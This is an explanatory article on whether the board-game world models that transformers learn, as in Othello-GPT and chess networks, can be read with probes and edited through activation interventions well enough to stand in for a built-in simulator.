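# Reading and editing the world models that neural networks learn, as a substitute for a built-in simulator

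## What a simulator does for an AI system, and what a network may learn instead

A world model is anything that represents the state of a situation and how that state changes. Engineers who want an AI system to plan ahead often give it one as a separate module, called a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A world model may also form on its own inside a neural network that researchers train only to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next move in a game record or the next word in a text. This is usually called an emergent world model. If people could read and edit it reliably, they might use it instead of building a simulator. Most of the evidence on whether they can comes from board games, because researchers can check what the network has learned against the game's true rules.

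### One chess move

Suppose a game of chess opens with pawn to e4, pawn to e5, knight to f3, knight to c6, pawn to d4 and pawn to h6. White then moves the bishop from f1 to b5.

The state before that move is everything about the past that affects what can happen next. It is mostly which piece stands on which square and whose turn it is. It also includes a few facts that a photograph of the board would not show, such as whether a king has already moved, since a king that has moved may not castle. It does not include the order of the earlier moves.

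The update rule T turns a state s and an action a into the next state, s′ = T(s, a). Here T empties f1, puts a white bishop on b5, gives the turn to Black and changes nothing else. Some consequences follow without separate updates: the bishop now attacks the knight on c6, and the squares between White's king and rook are empty, so White may castle next turn.

A program with a state and an update rule can answer "what if" questions. If a planner asks what happens when the bishop moves to a6, the simulator returns a board with the bishop there, and one of Black's legal replies is to capture it with the pawn from b7. The planner can learn, without playing the move, that it loses a bishop. It can also feed each new state back into T and follow a line for ten moves, which is harder for a model than making one good prediction. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey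 that has not yet been peer reviewed, sets three conditions for calling something a simulator. A simulator's predictions must stay usable over many steps, a changed action must change the predicted future in a stable and sensible way, and the predicted future must obey the laws of the domain. Meeting one condition does not guarantee meeting the others. For example, a program could produce legal games that ignore the move someone asked about.

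Jacob Andreas of MIT has proposed a scale that ranks models by the questions people can answer with them, and Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, explains it using the solar system. The lowest level is a lookup table, which stores answers to a fixed list of questions. Next is a map, which shows which planet is closest to the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where Mercury will be tomorrow, but only a gravitational simulator can show what would happen if the Sun became five percent heavier. On this scale, a board that researchers can read inside a network is a map, and it would have to move up two levels to replace a simulator.

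### A system with a simulator and a system without one

AlphaZero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level, has the structure of the board and the rules of the game built in (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent World Representations*). Its search tries out candidate moves on that built-in game. The designers know where the world model is because they built it, and an inspector can query it with any position and move. A simulator can still be wrong about the thing it imitates. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) treats the gap between the simulator and the true environment as what limits learned world models. An engineer can close that gap completely for chess, but doing so for traffic is hardly possible.

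A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has no such module. Researchers can train one on game records alone, and it then outputs only a probability for each possible next item. No part of the program is labeled "board", but following the chess game through the network helps show where a board might be.

Before training, people split the input sequence into units called tokens. In text, tokens are words or pieces of words. In a chess record, a token can be a square, so the bishop's move becomes two tokens, f1 and b5.

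The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

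Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares it to an addressable memory that parts of the network write to and read from. If layer three writes something about b5 into the stream, layer six can use it.

Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every game. Training adjusts the weights, which afterwards stay the same for every input.

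A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a chosen fact from activations, such as whether square b5 is empty. Training it requires many games for which they already know the answer. Researchers restrict a linear probe to weighted sums of the activations because a sufficiently powerful probe might compute the position itself from traces of the moves.

In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. They might alter the numbers that a probe reads as "bishop on b5" until the probe reads "b5 empty". If the network then predicts moves that are legal only without the bishop, it was probably using those numbers. A probe alone does not show that the network uses them. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples,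 but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

### Surface statistics or a model of the process

Language models predict text very well, but researchers disagree about how. On one view, training on prediction yields only surface statistics, meaning correlations with no causal model of whatever produced the sequence. Proponents argue that training rewards only correct predictions, so any shortcut that works on the training data is as good as the real rule. Mitchell describes a network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions. It learned to associate rulers with cancer because, in the training photographs, lesions beside a ruler were more often malignant.

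Language models are far larger than that network, and the current version of the view holds that they may learn far more shortcuts. In September 2025, Quanta Magazine illustrated it with the old story of the elephant, in which researchers look for the whole animal and find a bit of snake, a chunk of tree and some rope. According to Mitchell, prominent researchers including Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun reject the claim that language models have robust world models. They favour this kind of account, in which a language model mostly retrieves approximate matches from what it has memorised. The practical worry is that shortcuts fail out of distribution, on inputs unlike the network's training data.

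The other view is that the best way to predict a varied sequence is to model the process that produced it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls text a projection of the world, and claims that a network which predicts enough of it learns a compressed and usable representation of the world. The case is easy to make for board games, because there are far too many possible games to memorise. Whether a move is legal depends on the position, so a network that tracks the position needs a few rules instead of a great many special cases.

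Training may not find a compact solution even when one exists. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) call this an open problem in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, but they prove that networks will recover the hidden variables behind their data in one setting, where the network learns several tasks and is biased towards functions that combine few variables at a time. The proof needs further assumptions, which they call mild, and recovery depends on the network's architecture.

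Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, think it possible that many networks combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics. This would be a problem for using the world model as a simulator, because the part we can read would account for only some of the network's behaviour.

One way to approach the dispute is to test a network using the notation it was trained on. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on up to 200,000 chess games, with squares as tokens. They then gave it the beginning of a game and one extra token. After the six opening moves above and the token f1, the network's next token predicts where the piece on f1 will go. The legal answers are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. An answer of g1 would suggest that the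 network does not treat the piece as a bishop, and g2 that it has not accounted for White's own pawn on that square. The researchers could also prompt with f3 to test a knight move that nobody made in the real game. In a variant, they added the names of pieces to some moves in the training data, so that they could use the token for "knight" to prompt the network for a square where a knight stands.

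The researchers tested on positions from 51 to 100 moves into games that were not in the training data. When prompted with the piece that the player actually moved, the network trained on all 200,000 games gave a legal destination 97.7% of the time. With other movable pieces, the figure was 91.9%. A network trained on only 15,000 games scored 74.0% and 65.5%. Limiting the network's attention to the most recent 50 tokens also reduced accuracy, to 95.8% for the piece actually moved with the largest training set. A chess simulator could discard the old moves because it needs only the current state, but this network was more accurate when it could use the whole list.

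Toshniwal and colleagues inferred from transformers' behaviour that they can learn to track the board, but did not examine how the networks represent it internally. Li and colleagues examined this in Othello-GPT, a small transformer they trained to predict legal Othello moves. The internal representation matters because good behaviour can have a simpler explanation than a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg observe that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game.

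Kenneth Li illustrates the missing evidence with a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). A crow outside a window, which has never seen the board, hears two friends call out their Othello moves. After many games, it starts to call out legal moves itself. The friends then find two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like their current position. One of them rearranges the seeds while the crow is distracted, and the crow's next call is a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. The seeds correspond to what a probe reads, and rearranging them corresponds to an intervention.

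### Five jobs for a stand-in

Someone who inspects a planning system before it acts wants to check its plan against a description of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components for this: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. They argue that testing alone is too weak. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated over several months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. If the world model is to come out of the network itself, it has to do the following:

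1. Report the whole state correctly. A probe that reads 63 of 64 squares correctly may have missed the one with the queen on it, and an inspector who checks a plan against that board will approve plans that lose the queen. A clear display can make this worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency of operators to rely too much on authoritative-looking predictions even when they are flawed.

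2. Accept an edit and act on it. Many of the inspector's questions concern situations that have not happened, such as what the system would do if a road were closed. With a simulator one enters a different state. With a network someone has to change the activations so that the network continues as if the road were closed, and everything else about the state has to survive the change. This may take more than one edit: several layers can read and rewrite the same fact in the residual stream, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect that an effective intervention may have to cover several of them.

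3. Update the state by the right rule. To check a ten-step plan, the inspector needs ten correct updates in a row, and an early mistake spoils the rest. A network could hold an accurate board after every move without holding any rule that the inspector can run or read. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg in fact define a "world model" by the state alone and leave the effects of actions to future work. The rule should also be coherent, which means that the network treats two histories alike exactly when they lead to the same state. Otherwise the verdict on a plan could depend on how the system got to its starting point. When the world model is a readable program, as in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, people can check coherence directly. In a network they have to infer it.

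4. Stay correct in unfamiliar situations. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers might start to drive more aggressively around such cars. Planning itself also leads out of distribution, since a planner considers moves that no sensible player would have put in the training data. What the inspector would like is soundness, a guarantee that the network never produces an invalid continuation of a valid sequence. A high average score does not give that. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, makes a similar point about world models in general: predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in the state, in the dynamics or in the evaluation of plans can each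 lead to unsafe decisions.

5. Drive the system's choices. The activations might contain a perfect board in one part while the rest of the network computes its moves from another part. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe this possibility, and in that case the inspector would be studying something that has no effect on what the system does. They separate a world model that completely determines the output from one that affects only some aspect of it. The complete kind is unlikely to turn up in something like ChatGPT, they think, though it may be within reach for synthetic tasks. With anything less, the inspector has to find out which decisions bypass the board, because a check against the board says nothing about those.

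## Reading a board position from a network's activations

To use a network in place of a simulator, a user first has to read the state from the network's activations. A simulator stores the state in variables that anyone can print, but a network requires trained probes. Much of the evidence on how well probes work comes from Othello-GPT.

### The game and the network

Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. On each turn, a player must place a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs is trapped between it and another of the player's own discs. The player then turns the trapped discs over. A player who cannot do this misses a turn. Most games end after 60 moves, when the board is full.

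Othello suits this kind of experiment because the moves show directly which squares are empty, but the colour of each disc is hard to work out. Discs never leave the board, but a disc's colour depends on every capture that has affected it, and some discs turn over many times.

Othello-GPT has eight layers, and its residual stream holds 512 numbers for each move. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. When given the beginnings of unseen games, the version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain this result, because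 a network trained without any of the games that begin with one of Black's four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

These rates count only the network's most probable move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had a copy of the network generate 1,000 whole games by sampling each move from its probabilities, and 885 were legal from start to finish. Even a very low error rate per move can add up over a game, and the same problem arises below when errors on single squares add up over a board.

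### How to fit the probes

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the labels. For each position in each game, the researcher needs the true content of every square, for example black, white or empty. A program that knows the rules produces these labels by replaying the games.

2. Collect the activations. The researcher runs the games through the network, leaves its weights alone, and saves the 512 numbers in the residual stream after each layer and each move.

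3. Fit one probe for each square and each layer. A linear probe multiplies the activations x by a table of weights W to get three scores, one per label, and turns them into probabilities: p = softmax(Wx). With 64 squares and three labels, this comes to 192 weighted sums per layer. The researcher then tests the probes on positions that they have not seen.

4. Repeat the whole thing on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about Othello, so whatever a probe can read there comes from the input and from the probe itself.

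The last step matters because a probe can score well without reading much of the board. After t moves there are t + 4 discs on the board. Over the first 59 moves, the average is 34 discs and 30 empty squares, so a probe that always outputs "empty" is right 47% of the time. (Li and colleagues put the error of this constant guess at 52.95%, which is consistent, although a footnote in their paper gives 47%.) A probe that identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc at random is right on an average of 30 + 17 = 47 squares out of 64, or 73%. A score in the low seventies therefore suggests that the probe detects only which squares are occupied.

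### Black and white, or mine and yours

Linear probes did poorly at first. With the labels black, white and empty, Li and colleagues never got the error rate below 20%. The best layer of the network trained on random games gave 20.4%, and the best layer of a network with random weights gave 26.7%, almost exactly the coin-tossing score. They then tried a nonlinear probe, which passes the activations through a hidden layer before it computes the three scores. At the seventh layer of the trained network, the error fell to 1.7%. On the network with random weights it stayed above 25%, so the probe's hidden layer was apparently not working out the captures by itself from traces of the moves. They concluded that the trained network represents the board, but in a form that is nonlinear "in an essential way".

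In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network and changed only the labels. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. With the old labels, their linear probes reached 75.0% and their nonlinear probes 98.7%.

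A disc can switch between "mine" and "yours" without being turned over. Suppose Black opens on E3 and turns over the white disc on E4. The disc on E5 stays black, but it changes from "mine" to "yours" because it is now White's turn. When White replies on D3, E5 is still black, but it becomes "mine" again.

This is enough to defeat a linear probe for colour. Write o = +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it does not. Write t = +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when o and t have the same sign, so its colour is the product o × t. (Logicians call this kind of relation an exclusive-or.) If the network stores o and t separately, the best a linear probe can do is to compute a score ao + bt + k and answer "black" when the score is positive. It has to get four cases right:

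- When o and t are both +1 the disc is black, so a + b + k must be positive. When both are −1 it is also black, so −a − b + k must be positive. Adding the two gives 2k > 0.
- When o is +1 and t is −1 the disc is white, so a − b + k must be negative. In the opposite case −a + b + k must be negative. Adding these gives 2k < 0.

No choice of weights satisfies both. A nonlinear probe avoids this problem because one hidden unit can respond when o and t are both +1 and another when they are both −1. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes presumably learned this conversion. A linear probe can only find the empty squares and guess the colours of the rest, which should give about 73% accuracy. The observed 75% is slightly higher, probably because some squares are more often one colour at certain stages of the game. Li and colleagues' linear probes reached 79.6% on the same network, and it is not clear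 why.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello network and saw the same jump, from at most 75.8% with colours to 99.5% with mine and yours. They point out that the new labels suit the task, because the network has to predict moves for Black and White in turn, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "my discs" and "your discs". A network that used colours would need a separate version of the rule for each player. Both groups also found attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, that draw only on every second move in the list, which in most games means the moves of one player.

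The step number does not always show whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues treated Black as the player to move at every odd step, but if a player misses a turn, the same colour moves twice in a row and the alternation shifts. The game records do not mark missed turns, so Cao and colleagues replayed each game to work out who moves at each step.

Probes can read how the board has just changed as well as its current position. This will matter for the update rule. Nanda and colleagues trained another set of probes to recognise which discs the last move had flipped, and these scored up to 97.1 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses.

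### Chess

A chess square has thirteen possible states (empty, or occupied by one of six kinds of piece in either colour), compared with three in Othello. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the public database of Lichess, a chess website. The networks received the games in ordinary notation, one character at a time, so they had to learn even that "Nf3" is one move. After training, they made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively.

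Karvonen fitted linear probes on 10,000 games that the networks had not seen and tested them on another 10,000. He applied the lesson about mine and yours slightly differently, training one set of 64 probes for positions with White to move and another for positions with Black to move. Within each set t is constant, so the product o × t is either o or −o, and a linear probe can read the colour.

The best probes for the 16-layer network identified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for probes on a random network of the same shape. For the 8-layer network, the figures were 99.1% and 75.0%.

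| Study | Network | Labels | Probe | Best accuracy per square | Best on a random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Othello, 8 layers | black, white, empty | linear | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Othello, 8 layers | black, white, empty | nonlinear | 98.3% | 74.6% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Othello, 8 layers | black, white, empty | linear | 75.0% | |
| Nanda and colleagues | Othello, 8 layers | mine, yours, empty | linear | 99.6% | 37.0% |
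| Hazineh and colleagues | Othello, 8 layers | mine, yours, empty | linear | 99.5% | |
| Karvonen | chess, 8 layers | 13 contents | linear | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| Karvonen | chess, 16 layers | 13 contents | linear | 99.6% | 74.7% |

The 37.0% for a random network in Nanda and colleagues' experiment looks wrong, or at least not comparable with the other figures, since always answering "empty" scores higher. The baselines between 70% and 80% are better reference points. Relative to them, the probes recover nearly all of the board state that cannot already be recovered from a random network.

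The position becomes readable gradually across a network's layers. In Othello, mine-and-yours probes score 90.9% after the first layer and pass 99% only in the last few. In chess, the most accurate layer was the sixth of eight in the small network and the twelfth of sixteen in the large one. The large network thus took twice as many layers to reach a slightly more accurate board, although Karvonen had expected a deeper network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. Anyone who wants to read the board from a network's activations therefore has to search for the right layer in each new network.

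Karvonen's result also showed that a network can form a readable board from real games between people. The Othello results had suggested that a readable board might form only when the training games are random and cover everything, because Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes never got below 9.4% error on the network trained on championship games. Karvonen guesses that this network had too little data. The chess collection had about 120 times as many games as the larger of the two Othello championship collections. The chess networks also carried information about the players' skill. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a random network.

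### From squares to whole boards

Accuracy per square overstates how often the probes read the whole board correctly. If errors on different squares were independent, probes that get 99.6% of squares right would get all 64 right about 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴). At 99.1% per square, they would do so about 56% of the time.

Errors are probably not independent. If the network misses a capture in Othello, a whole line of discs may get the wrong owner at once. Chess probes that put a bishop on the wrong square get at least two squares wrong. Grouping raises the share of perfect boards, because the same number of wrong squares is spread over fewer positions. At 99.6% accuracy per square, the average board has 0.256 wrong squares. In the worst case, where no board has more than one, 74% of boards would be perfect. If every faulty board had three, about 91% would be. The true figure for these networks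 could lie anywhere in that region, and even 91% would mean a faulty board roughly every eleven positions.

For each position, Nanda and colleagues searched for the earliest layer at which the probes get all 64 squares right. The share of positions with no such layer grows towards the end of the game. They offer two explanations. The network may not compute an exact board late in the game, because by then most empty squares are legal moves and cruder clues are enough. Or it may be unable to compute the board after so many captures, and rely on those clues instead. Either way, the decoded board becomes less accurate as the game goes on, unlike a board that a program stores and updates.

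Empty squares in Othello are easy to read, and if the probes get all of them right, 99.6% accuracy across the board means misreading about one disc in 130. Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes of moderate size were less accurate on squares that had just changed, or had not changed for a long time, than on squares that had changed at some point in between. They infer that the network takes a while to register a change and later begins to lose it. The delay is inconvenient because someone inspecting the network will usually want to know about the squares that the last few moves affected.

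Karvonen gives an F1 score for each kind of chess piece, here on a scale up to 1. For the 16-layer network, the two lowest scores are for the opponent's king (0.983) and queen (0.986), compared with 0.997 for empty squares. These differences are small, but some pieces matter much more than others, and an average over squares gives little weight to a king because each side has only one.

### Other networks and other ways of reading

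Cao and colleagues confirmed the Othello figure in 2026 with new linear probes, which scored between 99.4% and 99.5% in each of the last three layers on 1,000 held-out games. Other researchers have recently examined whether recovering the board depends on this particular network or on using probes.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the largest with about seven billion parameters. When trained on the full set of random games, each model ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on text did not reliably help, and with the championship games it raised GPT-2's error from 5.6% to 13.6%. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error on random games rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, and a simulator has to handle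 many more steps than two.

Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes because they can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how the information is arranged as a whole. So they compared the models with each other. They took the last-layer activations of two models for the same moves, fitted a linear map from one set to the other, and measured how closely the mapped vectors pointed in the same direction as the second model's vectors. They ran the test both with and without giving the fitting procedure the matching pairs of vectors. Similarities ranged from 69% to 93% with the pairs and from 73% to 97% without them. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes had given.

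That conclusion seems too generous. Two networks can be similar because both encode the board or because both encode the recent moves. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games each, and models with that little training ranked an illegal move first 27% to 38% of the time on random games. If networks that make this many errors already look alike, their similarity doesn't show that they encode the board correctly. The study does show that Othello-GPT's near-perfect legal play is not peculiar to one architecture, but it does not replace reading the board square by square.

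A sparse autoencoder is a more direct alternative. Researchers train this small network, without labels, to rebuild activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where x is the activation vector, x̂ is the rebuilt version and h is the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps most features at or near zero. Researchers then look for features that correlate with something recognisable on the board.

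Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT learns layer by layer*, compared this method with linear probes on an Othello network of the same size. The accuracy of their probes rose with depth, but the autoencoder features showed more about what each layer contributes. In the first layer, the features that best matched the contents of a square were concentrated on corners and edges, as if the network were learning the shape of the board. In the second and fourth layers, the centre, where discs are flipped most often, became prominent. Layers two to four also had features that correlated with stable discs, which can't be flipped for the rest of the game. The details varied between training runs of the autoencoder, and Du and colleagues concede that a "stability" feature may be a mixture of simpler ones for edges and corners.

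This is useful for finding out what a network might contain, but it is a much weaker way to read the board than a probe. Du and colleagues counted a feature as a match for a square if it scored above 0.7 on AUROC, which is the chance that the feature is stronger on a random board where the square has the content in question than on one where it does not. Random guessing scores 0.5. An inspector could not check a plan with readings of that quality. The results also depend heavily on the design of the autoencoder. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on Othello-GPT, each adjusted to use roughly 200 of its 8,192 features at a time, and their F1 scores for reconstructing the board ranged from 0.464 to 0.938.

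The form of a probe also affects what researchers can see. An ordinary linear probe treats "mine on E5", "yours on E5" and "mine on E6" as unrelated directions in the activations. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three labels. It converts the activations into a table B and gives each combination the score rᵀBf. This probe also reaches 99%, with 56,582 parameters compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. A plot of its square vectors shows the rows and columns of the board, and the researchers could recover the separate linear probes almost exactly from its parameters. The "bag of directions" that Nanda and colleagues found was therefore accurate but left out the structure that the directions share.

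### The labels come from the researcher

A probe tests only for the categories used in its labels. Li and colleagues' linear probes alone would have suggested that Othello-GPT has no simple representation of the board. It does have one, but it classifies discs by owner instead of colour. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". A low score may mean that the information is missing, or that the researcher's labels don't match how the network represents it. People could find the better description in Othello because there are few sensible ways to describe a disc. Finding one would be harder for a road junction or a negotiation.

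Whether a representation counts as linear depends on which quantity one looks for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron holding the square of the distance between them. Someone looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, but Newton's law uses the square, so the square may be the natural quantity for the network to represent.

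Labels can also be wrong. Du and colleagues' rule for stable discs counts a disc on the edge as stable if it lies next to a stable disc, and does not mention colour. Suppose a black disc is in the corner, with a white disc beside it on the edge and an empty square after that. The rule counts the white disc as stable, but Black can flip it on the next move by playing on the empty square. A feature that matched these labels perfectly would therefore misclassify some discs.

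Labels can also be incomplete. Karvonen's thirteen labels leave out whether a king has already moved, so a set of probes could score 100% on them and still miss part of the state. The network might track this somewhere else in its activations, but the score wouldn't show it because the probes don't test for it. A network may also not use the board that probes can read from it. Hazineh and colleagues could read much of the board from a single-layer network, but their interventions suggested that the network did not use it to choose moves.

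Getting labels to train the probes is a further problem for anyone who hopes to do without a simulator. In board games, the labels come from a program that replays the moves under the true rules, which is already most of a simulator. The program has to label only a limited sample. Karvonen used 10,000 games, and Nanda and colleagues' probes converged after about 100,000 training examples. Without such a program, people would have to label a sample themselves or take the labels from records of what actually happened. They would also need more labelled cases to measure how often the probes are wrong.

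## Editing the board and checking the moves

A probe can accurately decode the board from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information to choose moves. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations until the probe decodes a different position, then check whether the network's moves fit that position. A network that replaced a simulator would have to be editable in the same way.

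### One edit, step by step

In the earlier Othello example, Black opened on E3 and turned over the disc on E4. Black now has discs on D4, E3, E4 and E5, and White has one on D5. White's legal replies are D3, F3 and F5. The edit will turn the disc on E4 back to white.

1. Run the network on the list of moves (here just E3) and pause partway through the layers.

2. Change the activations until the probe for E4 reads "mine" instead of "yours", since White is about to move. The list of moves stays as it is.

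3. Resume the computation, and repeat the change after later layers if necessary.

4. Use a program that knows the rules to list the legal moves on the edited board. White could now play C4, D3, E2, E6 or F5, but no longer F3.

5. Take the network's five most probable moves, because there are five legal ones. Count the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

Both lists have the same length, so every illegal move on the network's list displaces a legal one, and errors come in pairs. Without the edit, the network should rank D3, F3 and F5 highest, followed by two squares with probabilities close to zero. That would give between two and six errors, depending on those two squares, while a perfect edit would give none.

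Li and colleagues ran 1,000 cases on boards that can occur in legal play and another 1,000 on boards that cannot. The edited board in this example cannot occur, because Black's opening move always leaves four black discs and one white. Unreachable boards are a stricter test because they never appear in the training games, so the network cannot have memorised replies to them.

### Two ways to change the activations

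When researchers train a probe, they adjust its weights to fit the activations. Li and colleagues reverse this, keeping the probe fixed and adjusting the activations by gradient descent:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the activation vector, p(x) is the probe's reading of it and B′ is the board the researchers want. The loss L is large when the probe gives the wanted content a low probability. The derivative shows how a small change in each of the 512 numbers in x would affect the loss, and α sets how far to move them in the direction that reduces it. After several such steps, the network computes its next layer and the researchers edit the result again, repeating this up to the last layer. They edit only the vector at the most recent move.

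Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with one addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the linear probe's direction for the wanted content, such as "mine on E4". The probe's score for that content is the dot product p·x. The edit raises this score to p·x + α‖p‖², so a large enough α will always change the probe's reading.

The same algebra shows how an edit can affect other squares. If q is the direction for the content of another square, the score along q changes from q·x to q·x + αq·p. That score stays the same if q and p are at right angles. If they have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.2, it changes by a fifth as much as the edited square's score.

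The table gives the average number of errors per case in Othello.

| Experiment | No edit | Gradient edit | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, changing a disc's colour, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 | |
| Li and colleagues, changing a disc's colour, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 | |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

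Because errors come in pairs, an average of 0.10 errors per case means that at most 5% of cases had any error. For erasing a disc by vector addition, the figure is at most 1%. These are very good results, but the score only covers legal moves, so it would not show whether an edit also disturbed a disc that no legal move depended on.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the board indirectly. They picked a disc that the last move had flipped and subtracted the direction that their probes associated with "flipped". This reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. The network evidently uses its record of what has just changed, though editing the disc itself works better.

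### Where to edit

A simulator keeps the board in one place, so a change to it is final. In a transformer, later layers can undo an edit by using attention to bring in information from earlier moves, where the activations still describe the original game. In one case, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and their probe read its original colour again after the sixth. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the network stopped restoring the disc.

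Nanda and colleagues likewise found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that the network may still use what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream. Another possibility is self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a disturbance. Other researchers have seen this in language models and call it the Hydra effect.

Li and colleagues got their best results by editing the fourth through eighth layers. Edits to the first layers do damage because those layers have not yet formed a reliable representation of the board. If the edits start too late, the probe detects the new board, but the network has too few layers left to compute new moves.

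Hazineh and colleagues tested a larger edit on single layers. They chose a point in a game where two moves were possible, played one of them, and then changed the activations to match the board after the other. If the edit worked, the network would score the next moves much as it does when the other move has really been played. Over 50 games, the edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They appeared to have no effect in the last two layers, probably because the network had already used the board by then, although probes could still read it there with near-maximum accuracy.

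Nanda and colleagues edited many layers at once in 1,000 positions from the second half of the game, and reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. The board can therefore still affect the moves at that stage. The researchers suspect that the network relies on surface statistics late in the game because few continuations remain, but single-layer edits may fail there more because they leave other copies of the board unchanged.

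The chess networks depend on the layer too. Karvonen removed a piece from the 8-layer network's board by editing one layer at a time, and measured how many of its moves were legal without that piece:

| Layer edited | Moves legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

With no edit, 41.0% of the network's moves are legal on the altered board. Edits in the first two layers lower that share, and an edit in the last layer barely changes it. Editing a single layer can come within five percentage points of editing several, but only if the researcher picks the right layer and uses a stronger edit.

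### Removing a piece in chess

Karvonen's main experiment covers 5,000 positions. In each, he finds a piece the network is about to move, such as a pawn going from c2 to c3, and deletes it from a copy of the board. He then subtracts the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaves the game record unchanged, and samples five moves from the network's probabilities.

| Network | Edited? | Legal on the real board | Legal on the edited board |
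|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | no | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | yes | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | no | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | yes | 81.8% | 90.4% |

This test is more lenient than the one in Othello. The network does not have to find every legal move, and moves unrelated to the deleted pawn are mostly legal on both boards. Much of the gain could come from the network no longer moving the pawn. But at least 6.6% of the edited 16-layer network's moves (92.0 minus 85.4) are legal only on the edited board, such as a queen going from d3 to c2, where the pawn used to stand. Blocking the pawn's moves would not by itself produce these, so the edit must have changed more than the network's tendency to move the pawn.

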